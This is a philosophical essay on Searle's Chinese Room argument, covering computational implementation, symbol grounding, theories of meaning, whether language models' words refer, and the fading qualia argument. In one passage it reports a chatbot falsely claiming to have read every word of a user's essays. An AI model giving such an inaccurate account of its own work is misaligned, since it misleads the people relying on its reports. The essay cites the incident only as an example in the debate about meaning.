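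Andy Clark agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, at least if knowing means anything like understanding. He thought such programs lack the "variable and flexible substructures" of brains. A script has large units, such as ordering and paying, whereas the substructures that matter might appear only in a description as detailed as that of a neural network. Clark called his view microfunctionalism.

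In Chalmers's terms, a more detailed description has more components and more transitions that must hold, but his definition of implementation doesn't specify how much detail is enough. SAM may qualify if the description is too coarse, but if it is too fine, only a brain will, and functionalists are left with something like the identity theory. Searle found it odd that supporters of strong AI should appeal to neurons, because he had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that we can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works.

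Clark can answer that a neural network can run on chips, so he can hold that networks matter without holding that neurons do. But on a digital computer a network is a program, made up largely of multiplications and additions, and the man could memorise those too. The extra detail only makes his task longer. It helps against internalisation only if the man can work through a network's calculations without having the network's organisation. To show that, Clark would need something like the argument that Fodor didn't give.

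### Stomachs, thermostats and walls

The opposite danger is that implementation is too easy. Searle complained that the systems reply would credit his stomach with understanding. Neither the food nor the Chinese carries any information from the man's own point of view, he argued, but programmers could treat what enters and leaves the stomach as information if they wished. His more general complaint was that if having a mind depended on such interpretations, anybody could decide that people have no minds and that hurricanes do. He also asked what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. He thought a theory that ascribes beliefs to thermostats could never explain what distinguishes minds from other things.

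Functionalists can answer by looking at the transitions between a system's states. A simple thermostat has only two states, too few for a belief to be dogmatic. A stomach is more complicated, but there is no reason to think it has parts that would change as the Chinese program specifies if somebody asked a different question. Chalmers points out that every system implements a trivial automaton with only one state, but this is a problem for functionalism only if every system also implements the complicated automata.

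By 1990 Searle was claiming that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor of the time, because with so many molecules in motion some pattern of movement is bound to match the program. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, puts the number of atoms in a typical wall at more than 10²⁵, but observes that one could reasonably ask Searle to show that the pattern exists. Chalmers replies that even a perfect match would not be enough, because the wall almost certainly lacks the right causal organisation. If the wall implemented WordStar, a different keystroke, or whatever corresponds to one in the wall, would have led to a different result.

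Searle's wall example also fits badly with the Chinese Room. If everything implements every program, the man was already running the program for Chinese before he learned any rules, and there was no point in having him memorise it. Searle could reply that he was only drawing out the consequences of his opponents' idea of computation, but then the memorisation adds nothing to the argument.

### Putnam's theorem

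In an appendix to a 1988 book, Putnam gave the kind of proof that Searle's argument lacks. Chalmers's version of the proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks keep reaching it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Let s₁ be the range of states that it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range for the next minute, and so on up to s₇.
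3. Choose an automaton without inputs, such as one that alternates between two states and so goes through ABABABA.
4. Let *a* be the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let *b* be the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
5. The rock then goes through *abababa*, and the laws of physics together with the outside influences determine each change. So it implements the automaton.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, so if implementing such an automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

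Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched the rock to only one run of the automaton. If a lorry had gone past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that is not on the list. And if the automaton, like the device with two switches, has states that this run never visits, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

However, Chalmers then showed how to meet his own objection. Suppose a system contains a clock, which goes through its states regardless of its surroundings, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and other settings of the dial can stand for states the actual run never visits. Such a system implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concluded that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each of their states has only one possible successor, as in a wind-up toy.

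Putnam also argued that anything with the right outward behaviour implements any automaton with those inputs and outputs, so functionalism collapses into behaviourism. His argument fails as it stands because he considered only the inputs that actually arrive. But Chalmers showed that the claim holds for any system that also has a dial and a record of all its inputs. With these additions, the machine that always prints 0 would also count as testing for primes.

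This result implies that if implementation required only a match between total states, an operator who had a dial in his pocket, remembered every question and gave the right Chinese answers by *any* method would be running every program that gives the same answers. Searle's complaint that the case for the Chinese subsystem rests on its answers would then be nearly right.

Chalmers introduced components to prevent this. A system could fake them only if each part recorded everything the other parts had done. With three components, it would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. No such system could exist in practice, although Chalmers admits that his definition would wrongly count it as an implementation if it did. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition but did not work this out.

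Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account still does not block the arguments that implementation is trivial. He also says it matters whether implementation is objective, because if what a thing computes depends on our beliefs and interests, then explaining the mind as a computation means explaining minds partly in terms of minds.

Chalmers's appeal to transitions that never happen is controversial too, and Bishop disputes it in a rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Maudlin had already raised a similar problem about consciousness. Disabling a connection that a system isn't using seems unlikely to change what the system experiences at the time. The problem is less serious for understanding, because whether someone has understood a question about a hamburger depends partly on how she would have answered a slightly different one.

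The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a different restriction, which Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2024. All the physical states that stand for one computational state must be equally informative about the course of the computation, and no more informative than the computational state itself. Putnam's rock fails this test because someone who knows that the rock is in s₃ knows how far the sequence has got, while someone who knows only that the automaton is in A does not.

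### What functionalists can say about the operator

These restrictions rule out the wall and the rock, but they do not clearly rule out the operator, who by stipulation would answer any question correctly. Searle needs a case in which the right organisation is present but understanding is absent. Functionalists can either deny that the operator has the right organisation or accept that something in his head understands Chinese.

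Functionalists can protect their view from the example by denying that the man reproduces the right causal organisation when he follows the rules, but the reasons for denying this apply to much more than the man. If he fails because every step goes through a single reader, which fetches a stored item, compares it with another and records the result, so does a conventional processor. If he fails because he has never used the Chinese symbols in dealing with an actual hamburger, so does a computer that only exchanges text. And if he fails because he has to understand his instructions, functionalists must explain why what fills a causal role matters here and nowhere else. They also have to give up strong AI in Searle's sense, though many would be willing to do so.

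People who think that understanding requires only the steps of a program, however they come about, are more consistent if they accept that something understands, because they then need no special rule about people. But this commits them to a Chinese speaker who exists only while another man concentrates, and who might take years to produce a simple greeting. They would also have to accept stranger cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett reports Lawrence Davis's 1974 example, in which telephone lines and offices full of clerks do the work of a giant robot's nervous system. Even if the clerks are only doing their jobs, the robot is in pain if the whole arrangement satisfies the functionalist's theory of pain.

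These consequences are odd, but that alone doesn't refute them. The greater problem is that anyone who accepts them needs a positive reason to believe that organisation is enough for a mind, and a definition of implementation does not supply one. Chalmers calls his account of implementation the easy half of the story. The harder half is to show that minds arise from the properties that a computational description captures.

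## How symbols inside a system could come to mean something

Understanding a word involves knowing what it is about, and Searle thought that no program could provide this knowledge, whatever ran it. Ten years after his original article, he made the point in a short deductive argument.

### The argument from axioms

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, starts from three premises that he calls axioms:

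1. Computer programs are syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.

Searle concludes that programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. "Syntax" covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them. A rule might tell a machine to print a 0 and move one square left, whatever the 0 stands for. "Semantics" covers what symbols or thoughts are about.

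Most of the dispute concerns the third axiom, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which the room is supposed to support. According to Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies*, Searle described the Chinese Room in 1994 as an attempt to prove this. Yet in the 1990 article he also calls the axiom a logical truth and says that at one level it is true by definition, in which case it is hard to see why it would need a thought experiment. If the axiom means only that form and meaning are different things, the definitions do establish it, but form could still give rise to meaning. The definitions are not enough if it means that no amount of symbol handling could ever produce understanding. Searle then has to rely on the man in the room, and so on the same doubtful step from the man's ignorance to the system's.

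### Recipes and magnets

Another objection is that a program may be syntactic, but a computer running it is a physical thing with causes and effects. Chalmers (1990), in *Re: No more Chinese rooms, please?*, a post to an internet discussion group, makes the point with a parody:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Cakes are tasty.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for tastiness.
4. Therefore following a recipe cannot be sufficient to produce a cake.

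A recipe is only text, but a cook who follows it produces something with properties that no text has. Chalmers compares the cook to the compiler or interpreter that gets a machine to run a program. Melnyk (1996) also attacks the first axiom. He accepts that it is true on Searle's account of what a program is and what running one involves, but offers another account that does not obviously combine with the other two axioms to refute strong AI.

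The parody does expose a gap in Searle's argument, because his axioms are about programs and strong AI is about running them. But a recipe lists ingredients, so someone who followed its steps with plaster and sawdust would not get a cake. A program doesn't specify what it must be made of, and strong AI implies that no particular material is needed.

Searle had used a similar point against the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. They imagined someone who denies that light is electromagnetic because waving a magnet in a dark room doesn't light it up. They suggested that shuffling symbols in a room may seem just as unlikely to produce understanding only because we do not yet know enough. Searle replied that if syntax is purely abstract, it has no physical powers for later research to discover. If the powers belong to the physical machine, he argued, the comparison with light may hold,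 but on the strong AI view the machine's physical features do not matter.

A third possibility is that what matters is the pattern of causes in the machine. This pattern is more than an abstract formula, but different materials can share it. Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Digestion is not one, because if metal parts gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system and interacted in the same way, the system would eventually stop breaking down food. Flying is not one either, since an aeroplane on the ground can have the same internal organisation as one in the air. Chalmers thinks that most mental properties are organisational invariants, and if he is right, Searle's dilemma fails.

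However, like Block with his "narrow" mental states, Chalmers makes an exception for properties that depend partly on a creature's surroundings. These include knowledge and, on some views, what a belief is about, so the exception could cover thoughts about hamburgers.

### Whether syntax depends on an observer

The first axiom of Searle's original argument assumed that computers at least have syntax. He came to think this conceded too much, and he withdraws the assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody claims that one could be made out of pigeons. People do claim this of computers, because anything counts as a computer if somebody can treat its states as 0s and 1s. Searle concludes that syntax is relative to an observer. A physical state is a symbol only for someone who uses or interprets it as one, whereas a heart pumps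 blood whatever anyone thinks of it. He says a stricter definition of computation might avoid the result that everything is a computer, but syntax would still be relative to an observer.

A simple electrical gate shows how far he is right. Suppose its inputs and output are always at either 4 or 7 volts.

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 volts | 4 volts | 4 volts |
| 4 volts | 7 volts | 4 volts |
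| 7 volts | 4 volts | 4 volts |
| 7 volts | 7 volts | 7 volts |

Suppose a gate outputs 7 volts when both its inputs are 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts stands for "true" and 4 for "false", the gate computes "and". If 4 volts stands for "true" and 7 for "false", it computes "or". The wiring doesn't determine which description is correct, but it does determine the output voltage for each pair of inputs. A functionalist who cares about causal organisation needs only these facts about voltages, which are as independent of observers as the pumping of a heart.

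Searle's later argument also gives little support to his case about the man who memorises the program. Searle says that when a person consciously works through a program, the program really exists and affects what happens. The man himself tells one shape from another and acts on the difference. So his symbols have a syntax without anyone outside assigning it, and if they have no meaning, something else must explain why.

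### Meaning as a place in a network

According to theories of inferential role, also called conceptual role, a symbol gets its meaning from its connections with other symbols. On this view, part of what makes a word mean "hamburger" is that people infer "He ate something" from "He ate a hamburger", and "He probably sent it back" from "It was burned to a crisp". Ned Block defended a version in 1986, although he thought the role inside the head was only one component of meaning and reference to things outside was another.

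William Rapaport holds that the right kind of syntax can provide semantics. We normally think of semantics as a relation between words and things, but a mind can use only its own representations of things. If the word "hamburger" and a representation of hamburgers are both inside the system, the relation between them is between internal symbols. In 2006, Rapaport illustrated this with Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned what "water" meant when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. On his account, she linked an internal representation of the word to an internal representation of the water. But real water had to produce the sensation, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems that a program could understand words.

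On this theory, the memorised characters for "hamburger", like the sentence about Harbin, have one role in the man's own thinking and another in the Chinese-answering system. In the system they are connected with the characters for bread, beef, restaurants and complaints, so they could mean hamburger there while meaning nothing to the man, which is the result defenders of the systems reply want.

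The usual objection is that the same network fits many interpretations. Searle supposes that the man in the room treats the symbols as chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. He asks which meaning the symbols then have. The example is unconvincing as it stands, because most ways of pairing Chinese sentences with chess moves would soon produce illegal moves. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise the same difficulty with the word "and", which ought to be an easy case for the theory. A logic student learns to infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and to infer each of them from "A and B". An electrical circuit can match this pattern, so the pattern alone does not show that the word expresses a relation between statements. The things it connects must already be statements that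 can be true or false.

Hilary Putnam gave a more general argument around 1980. Take any one-to-one rearrangement *h* of all the objects in the world, for instance one that swaps each hamburger with some umbrella and leaves everything else alone. Reinterpret every name so that it refers to *h*(a) instead of a, and reinterpret "ate" as a new relation, ate\*, chosen so that:

> a ate b if and only if h(a) ate\* h(b)

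If we do the same for every other word that describes things, each sentence keeps its truth value and every valid inference stays valid, although "hamburger" now applies to umbrellas. No set of inferences, however large, can rule out this reinterpretation.

David Lewis replied that ate\* is an unnatural relation, and that words refer to the most natural things that fit their use. Many philosophers find this plausible, but it makes the theory depend on a fact about the world that no program contains. Others extend the network into the world, so that a word's role includes what makes people say it and what they do as a result. This rules out the rearrangement, because people see, order and bite into hamburgers, not umbrellas. On this view, a man who has only memorised rules for written conversation does not have a word's whole role in his head.

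### The right connection to hamburgers

Other theories explain a symbol's meaning by its connection to the world. In the crudest of these, a symbol means whatever causes it. But a veggie burger in a dim restaurant can make someone think "hamburger". We want to say that this thought is mistaken, but on this theory it would be correct, because the symbol would mean "hamburger or dimly lit veggie burger".

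Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan proposed different ways to explain how a symbol can be applied to the wrong thing. On Fodor's view, a symbol means hamburgers, even if veggie burgers also cause it, when veggie burgers cause it only because hamburgers do and hamburgers would still cause it if veggie burgers did not. Dretske started from the idea that a state can indicate something, as smoke indicates fire. In his later work, an inner state represents hamburgers if it came to control behaviour because it indicated them, usually through learning. The state can then be wrong, as a fuel gauge can, without changing what it is supposed to indicate. For Millikan, a symbol's meaning depends on what had to be true in the past for the mechanisms that use it to do their job. Because her theory depends on history, it implies that a newly created duplicate of a man would have no thoughts about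 hamburgers, however well he talked about them.

The memorised characters largely fail to meet the first two theories' conditions for meaning. If someone puts a hamburger in front of the man, nothing happens in the Chinese-answering system. Its symbol for hamburger becomes active when he reads a note containing certain marks, so if the symbol directly indicates anything, it indicates those marks. It has some connection to hamburgers, but only through the thoughts of the person who wrote the note.

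Millikan's theory makes it easier for the system's symbols to have meaning. The programmers would have corrected a rule that produced the answer that people drink hamburgers, so the rules that survived did so partly because of what hamburgers are like. The fact that the programmers already understood Chinese does not show that the system's meanings are merely borrowed from them, since children also learn to use words properly by being corrected by parents who already understand them, and nobody concludes that the children's meanings are borrowed. A better objection is that a child who has learned the word "hamburger" can also recognise a hamburger, while the system cannot.

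Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, questions whether causal links alone could give a symbol its meaning. Someone's use of the word "gold" has causal links to gold, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Drawing on Putnam's later work, Müller argues that to select the right link we must mention the speaker's desire to refer to that metal, and a desire is already about something.

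Müller turns this into a dilemma for the view that the mind is a digital computer. If it computes with meaningful symbols, they must have their meanings before it can think, so it cannot acquire them by thinking. If it computes with meaningless symbols, it has no attention, interest or intention with which to attach them to things. Either way, he concludes, some meanings must be innate. The first half seems right, but the second assumes that only a mind that already has meaningful thoughts could connect a symbol with a thing, which Dretske and Millikan deny. On their theories, natural selection and trial-and-error learning make the connection without anyone intending it. Müller's challenge is still useful because, to meet it, they must describe the whole process without mentioning interests or intentions.

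### The robot reply

If the problem is that the symbols have no connection to hamburgers, an obvious remedy is to connect them. Searle attributes to Yale the suggestion that a computer would have genuine understanding if it were inside a robot with a television camera and working arms and legs. He replies that this already concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he does not know this. He has more symbols to work with, but he sees no hamburger and intends no movement.

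Searle is right about the concession, but his argument that the camera adds nothing is weaker, since it again infers what the robot lacks from what the man inside it lacks. Fodor objected that connections through a little man are the wrong ones. Some strange causal links with objects would not count as seeing, but that does not show that seeing doesn't depend on causal links. Searle replied that whatever caused the symbols to appear, someone could handle them without knowing what they were about. Fodor's argument is logically stronger, although he still had to say which connections are the right ones.

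Memorisation also works less well for the robot than for the room. If the camera and motors remain outside the man, Searle can't say that the whole system is inside the man. If the man uses his own eyes instead, the rules have to tell him what to do when he sees certain things. A rule that told him to write a certain shape whenever he saw a hamburger would start to teach him Chinese.

Stevan Harnad, who accepts Searle's argument against programs, based a positive theory on the difference between manipulating symbols and turning light into signals. A person can take over any symbol manipulation by following rules, but can't take over the conversion of light that way. In 1990 Harnad compared a pure symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. He called the task of escaping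 this circle the symbol grounding problem.

Harnad's solution was to connect some basic words to the ability to pick out the things they name, by learning which features of a sensory image distinguish those things. Other words could then be grounded through descriptions that use the basic ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, may recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. Similarly, a system that could identify beef patties and bread rolls might learn "hamburger" from a description. The memorised characters are ungrounded because nothing in the system that answers in Chinese can tell a hamburger from a shoe. But Harnad did not claim that grounding is all there is to meaning, and a robot that sorted hamburgers perfectly might still not understand anything.

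### Which of these theories are functionalist

Inferential role theories that count only a symbol's role inside the system are functionalist in the strictest sense, and they are the only theories discussed here on which a program could supply all of a symbol's meaning. They are also the most vulnerable to the umbrella argument. If the role includes relations to things outside the system, such as hamburgers, the theory is still functionalist, but it requires inputs and outputs that a text program lacks.

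Causal theories fit functionalism less neatly. Fodor's position is roughly that a state is a *belief* because of its functional role and is *about hamburgers* because of its causal link to them. Millikan uses "function" in the biologist's sense of what something is for, so on her theory two systems with the same present organisation can differ in meaning. Harnad called his view robotic functionalism because he cared about what a system can do in the world, including things that computation alone cannot do. None of these views requires neurons, so someone can agree with Searle that running the memorised program does not produce an understanding of "hamburger" and still reject his view that what is missing is biological.

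### Whether a language model's words refer

Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text, have made this dispute practical. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate.

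The octopus example has proved a poor predictor of performance, since chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had seen only the messages between two people, whereas a model's training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks. But the claim about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus failing. If Searle is right, his man gives perfect answers without understanding anything.

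Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen gave an externalist reply, on which what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt it, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She refers to Peano even though her only belief about him is wrong, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. A language model also takes its words from texts in which they already have a history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that these histories can fix what its words refer to, even if nothing in the text alone could.

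Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a word requires an intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this kind of externalism, observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider a woman who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. They expect most people to say that she spoke falsely, and conclude that her intention helps determine what her word meant. The intention need not be conscious, but a concept of the animal has to explain why she spoke. They argue that language models have no such intentions. The word "bat" enters a model as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever sense is relevant, and the same type of model can process protein sequences without any sign that they are not language. In their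 view, the output has only "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

Some of this evidence is weak. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that current models compute a further representation of each word that varies with its context, so "racket" can have different effects near "tennis" and near "noise". The fact that one type of model can process many kinds of data also proves little, since neurons are involved in both grammar and hunger.

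Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument against the suggestion that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with wildly different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same internal settings and outputs as one trained on English. This is persuasive against anyone who thinks the model's inner workings alone fix what its words mean. It does not refute Mandelkern and Linzen, who would expect the two models' words to refer to different things because the words have different histories.

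Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, whose account is closer to Millikan's, argued in 2023 that training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world, particularly when people reward it for accurate answers. They also deny that images or a robot body are necessary or sufficient for this kind of reference. Many chatbots now process images, but Searle could say that images reach the system only as more symbols. The proposal's weak point is that people often reward answers that merely sound right, so it is unclear whether training selects for states that track hamburgers or for answers about hamburgers that please people.

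Stone and Stojnić reject the premise that meaningful words require an intention to communicate. They imagine a doctor who writes a message telling his child not to forget the test at 4pm, but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse acts on it, she can fairly say that she was following instructions. This case is not decisive, because the doctor did intend those words for somebody. Slips of the tongue are better evidence, because someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has produced the word "bat" without intending to. Stone and Stojnić conclude that which word a speaker produces depends on the mechanism that selected it and on the word's history in the language. They think a chatbot's output can meet these conditions.

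They also argue that critics of chatbots rely on the output having meaning. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether it was really reading her essays, it answered that it was reading "every word". It wasn't reading them. But we can call the answer false only if it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the answer is false on the meaning readers give it. But a reader who took the answer to be about someone else's essays would have misread it, which is easier to explain if the words have a meaning of their own.

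Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, a chatbot need not understand what it produces, and they do not claim that it does. On their view, words can be meaningful even if whatever produced them did not understand them. The notes that Searle's man hands out might be Chinese sentences about hamburgers, even though he has no idea what they are about.

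## Whether biology or conscious experience is what the system lacks

If the man's notes can be meaningful Chinese sentences even though he understands none of them, understanding must take more than producing meaningful words. Searle thought the biology of brains supplies what is missing. In later work he also tied understanding to conscious experience. These claims need separate arguments, because experience might not depend on biology, and understanding might not depend on experience.

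### Leaves, storms and calculators

Searle took it to be an empirical fact that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality. He thought it followed trivially that any other thinking thing must have causal powers equal to the brain's. His view, which he later called biological naturalism, is that the brain produces understanding much as a leaf produces sugar.

A computer can model every chemical step of photosynthesis without making any sugar, and a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. Searle asked why a simulation of understanding should be any different. The comparison is good because it treats the mind as part of nature. If other biological processes need the right physical causes, functionalists have to explain why understanding needs only the right pattern.

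However, very different materials can sometimes perform an organ's function, as Block's dialysis machine illustrates. The storm example supports the claim that simulating a process is not the same as duplicating it, but it gives no reason to think that only biological materials can duplicate it.

Searle also argued that a running program, considered purely as a formal pattern, has only the power to bring about the next stage of the pattern. Anything else the machine does depends on what it is made of, and the same program could run on a machine that doesn't do it. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had shown how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If this computer runs the program and understands nothing, the program is not enough for understanding. But the argument assumes that the computer understands nothing, which a determined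 defender of strong AI will not grant.

Searle also accused strong AI of a kind of dualism. Its supporters don't believe in souls, but they think that what is essential to a mind has no particular connection with the brain. Functionalists can answer that there is nothing ghostly about a novel, even though it doesn't depend on any particular paper or ink, and that nobody can read it without a physical copy. They deny that the mind needs one special material, but this doesn't imply that it needs no material.

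Some simulations also duplicate what they simulate. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* observes that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies, and that an emulator of an old Atari console lets people play its games. Searle would dispute the calculator example, since he wrote that a computer asked for 2 plus 2 will print 4 with no idea that the symbol means 4. Neither the calculator nor the storm can show whether understanding is something a brain does or something it produces, because people who hold the first view find the calculator persuasive and people who hold the second are persuaded by the storm.

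Searle's concession about Martians makes the dispute partly empirical. He compared asking whether their different brains could produce intentionality to asking whether something without the chemistry of chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But chemists know that photosynthesis produces sugar, so they can test whether an unfamiliar substance produces it too. It is harder to say what the brain's special powers produce. It can't just be intelligent speech and action, since Searle thinks a program could produce those without any understanding. Conscious experience is a more promising candidate, though it would be harder to test for than sugar.

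### Machines that do more than run programs

One reply to Searle is that AI need not be limited to digital computers, and that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes understanding requires. Searle heard this reply at Berkeley and called it the many mansions reply. His only objection was that it trivialises strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces cognition. He had attacked the more precise thesis that mental processes are computations over formally defined elements.

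That seems a fair answer, but it limits what Searle can claim. An engineer could accept his whole argument and still try to build a machine that understands, as long as the machine did more than run a program. A functionalist could also agree that brains have special causal powers, and say that these powers consist in how neurons affect one another. The dispute would then be about whether the same organisation in another material would have those powers too.

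### The water pipes

The brain simulator reply, which Searle attributes to Berkeley and MIT, appeals to this kind of copy. A program simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story and answers questions about it. The machine can even run many programs in parallel, to match how the brain presumably works. Defenders of the reply argue that if we deny that the machine understands the story, we must also deny that the speaker does, because nothing differs at the level of the synapses.

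Searle answers with the example of a man working the valves in a system of water pipes. He thinks it clear that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and absurd to suppose that the two together do. To anyone tempted by that idea, he replies that the man could internalise the pipes as well. He concludes that the simulation copies "the wrong things about the brain", because it reproduces the formal structure of the neuron firings but not their causal properties.

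The original Chinese room argument relied on the man's confidence that he didn't understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the water-pipe version relies instead on the feeling that waterworks are not the sort of thing that understands. It traces this feeling to the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk into it as into a mill. A visitor would see only parts pushing on other parts, and nothing to explain a perception. But squirts of chemicals, which are all a visitor to an enlarged brain would see, wouldn't explain a perception either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly argued in 2002 that Searle's reasoning would seem to show that brains can't understand, since they work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves.

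Searle can answer that we already know that brains understand. That is true, but a brain is also a large collection of meaningless parts. If a brain understands Chinese, the fact that the system of pipes consists of meaningless parts is no evidence that it doesn't.

Internalising the pipes weakens Searle's example. Real pipes offer at least some test of whether a different material could have the brain's powers. If the causal properties of neurons are what matter, imagined pipes have no chance of sharing them, even if real pipes might, so the man's failure to understand is weak evidence about real pipes.

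### Replacing neurons with chips

In his 1980 commentary on Searle's article, the psychologist and computer scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing more and more of the cells in your brain with chips, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He suggested that, on Searle's view, you would go on speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it, though other people would still take the noises for words.

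This is awkward for Searle, who would have to say when the meaning stopped and why nothing else changed. The difficulty is smaller if meaning depends on history, because the chips would then inherit their roles from neurons shaped by years of contact with hamburgers. But such a theory doesn't help Searle, since it implies that your words would keep their meaning even in silicon.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines the neuron-replacement story with the Chinese Room. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each dead neuron with an artificial one, which Searle operates by radio from the room. When a light comes on, he follows a program and works switches, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals just as the old one did. Neither man knows of the other. Otto keeps conversing, and eventually Searle is running his entire brain.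 It is hard to believe that Otto stops understanding English because somebody elsewhere is working the switches, and Searle's inability to follow Otto's conversation is irrelevant.

### The fading qualia argument

The best-known argument of this kind concerns experience. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that any system with the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain would have the same experiences. The organisation has to be detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. In outline, the argument runs:

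1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon system with the same detailed organisation as a conscious person, has no experiences at all.
2. There could then be a series of cases between the person and Robot, with one more neuron replaced by a chip in each case and the organisation unchanged throughout.
3. The person at the start of the series has vivid experiences, so either they vanish all at once at some step, or they fade.
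4. If they vanish all at once, replacing a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. If they fade, somebody in the middle of the series has faint experiences but sincerely reports vivid ones, and is wrong about nearly everything he feels.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the supposition about Robot is probably false.

Chalmers calls the person in step 5 Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. His reasoning and attention are sound. Chalmers admits that such a person is logically possible, but thinks we have good evidence that rational, conscious beings are not so out of touch with their own experience.

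Searle described a different outcome in 1992. As the chips take over, the patient goes blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice announcing that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could account for these new thoughts. The remaining neurons fire as they would have anyway, and Searle surely wouldn't attribute the thoughts to the chips. This reply is convincing, because it would be strange for a biological theory to imply that a patient could be horrified without any difference in how his brain works.

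A better objection concerns step 5. People with a rare condition called Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers says that their capacity to form beliefs is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) reports Block's 2023 objection that Joe is impaired too, because his introspection is misfiring badly. To say that nothing can be wrong with Joe because his organisation is normal would assume what Chalmers is trying to prove. It is also odd to rely on Joe's word. Anyone who denies that Robot is conscious already thinks that a fluent, sensible speaker can be entirely wrong about having experiences, and our confidence in such reports is based only on people whose brains contain no chips.

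Mogensen tries to avoid both outcomes in step 3. Suppose someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. If an experience is a certain pattern of *brain* activity, something similar could happen to Joe. It becomes unclear whether his half-silicon pattern counts as brain activity, and so whether he is having the original vivid experience or none, but his experience doesn't get dimmer. Joe is then never both definitely conscious and definitely mistaken.

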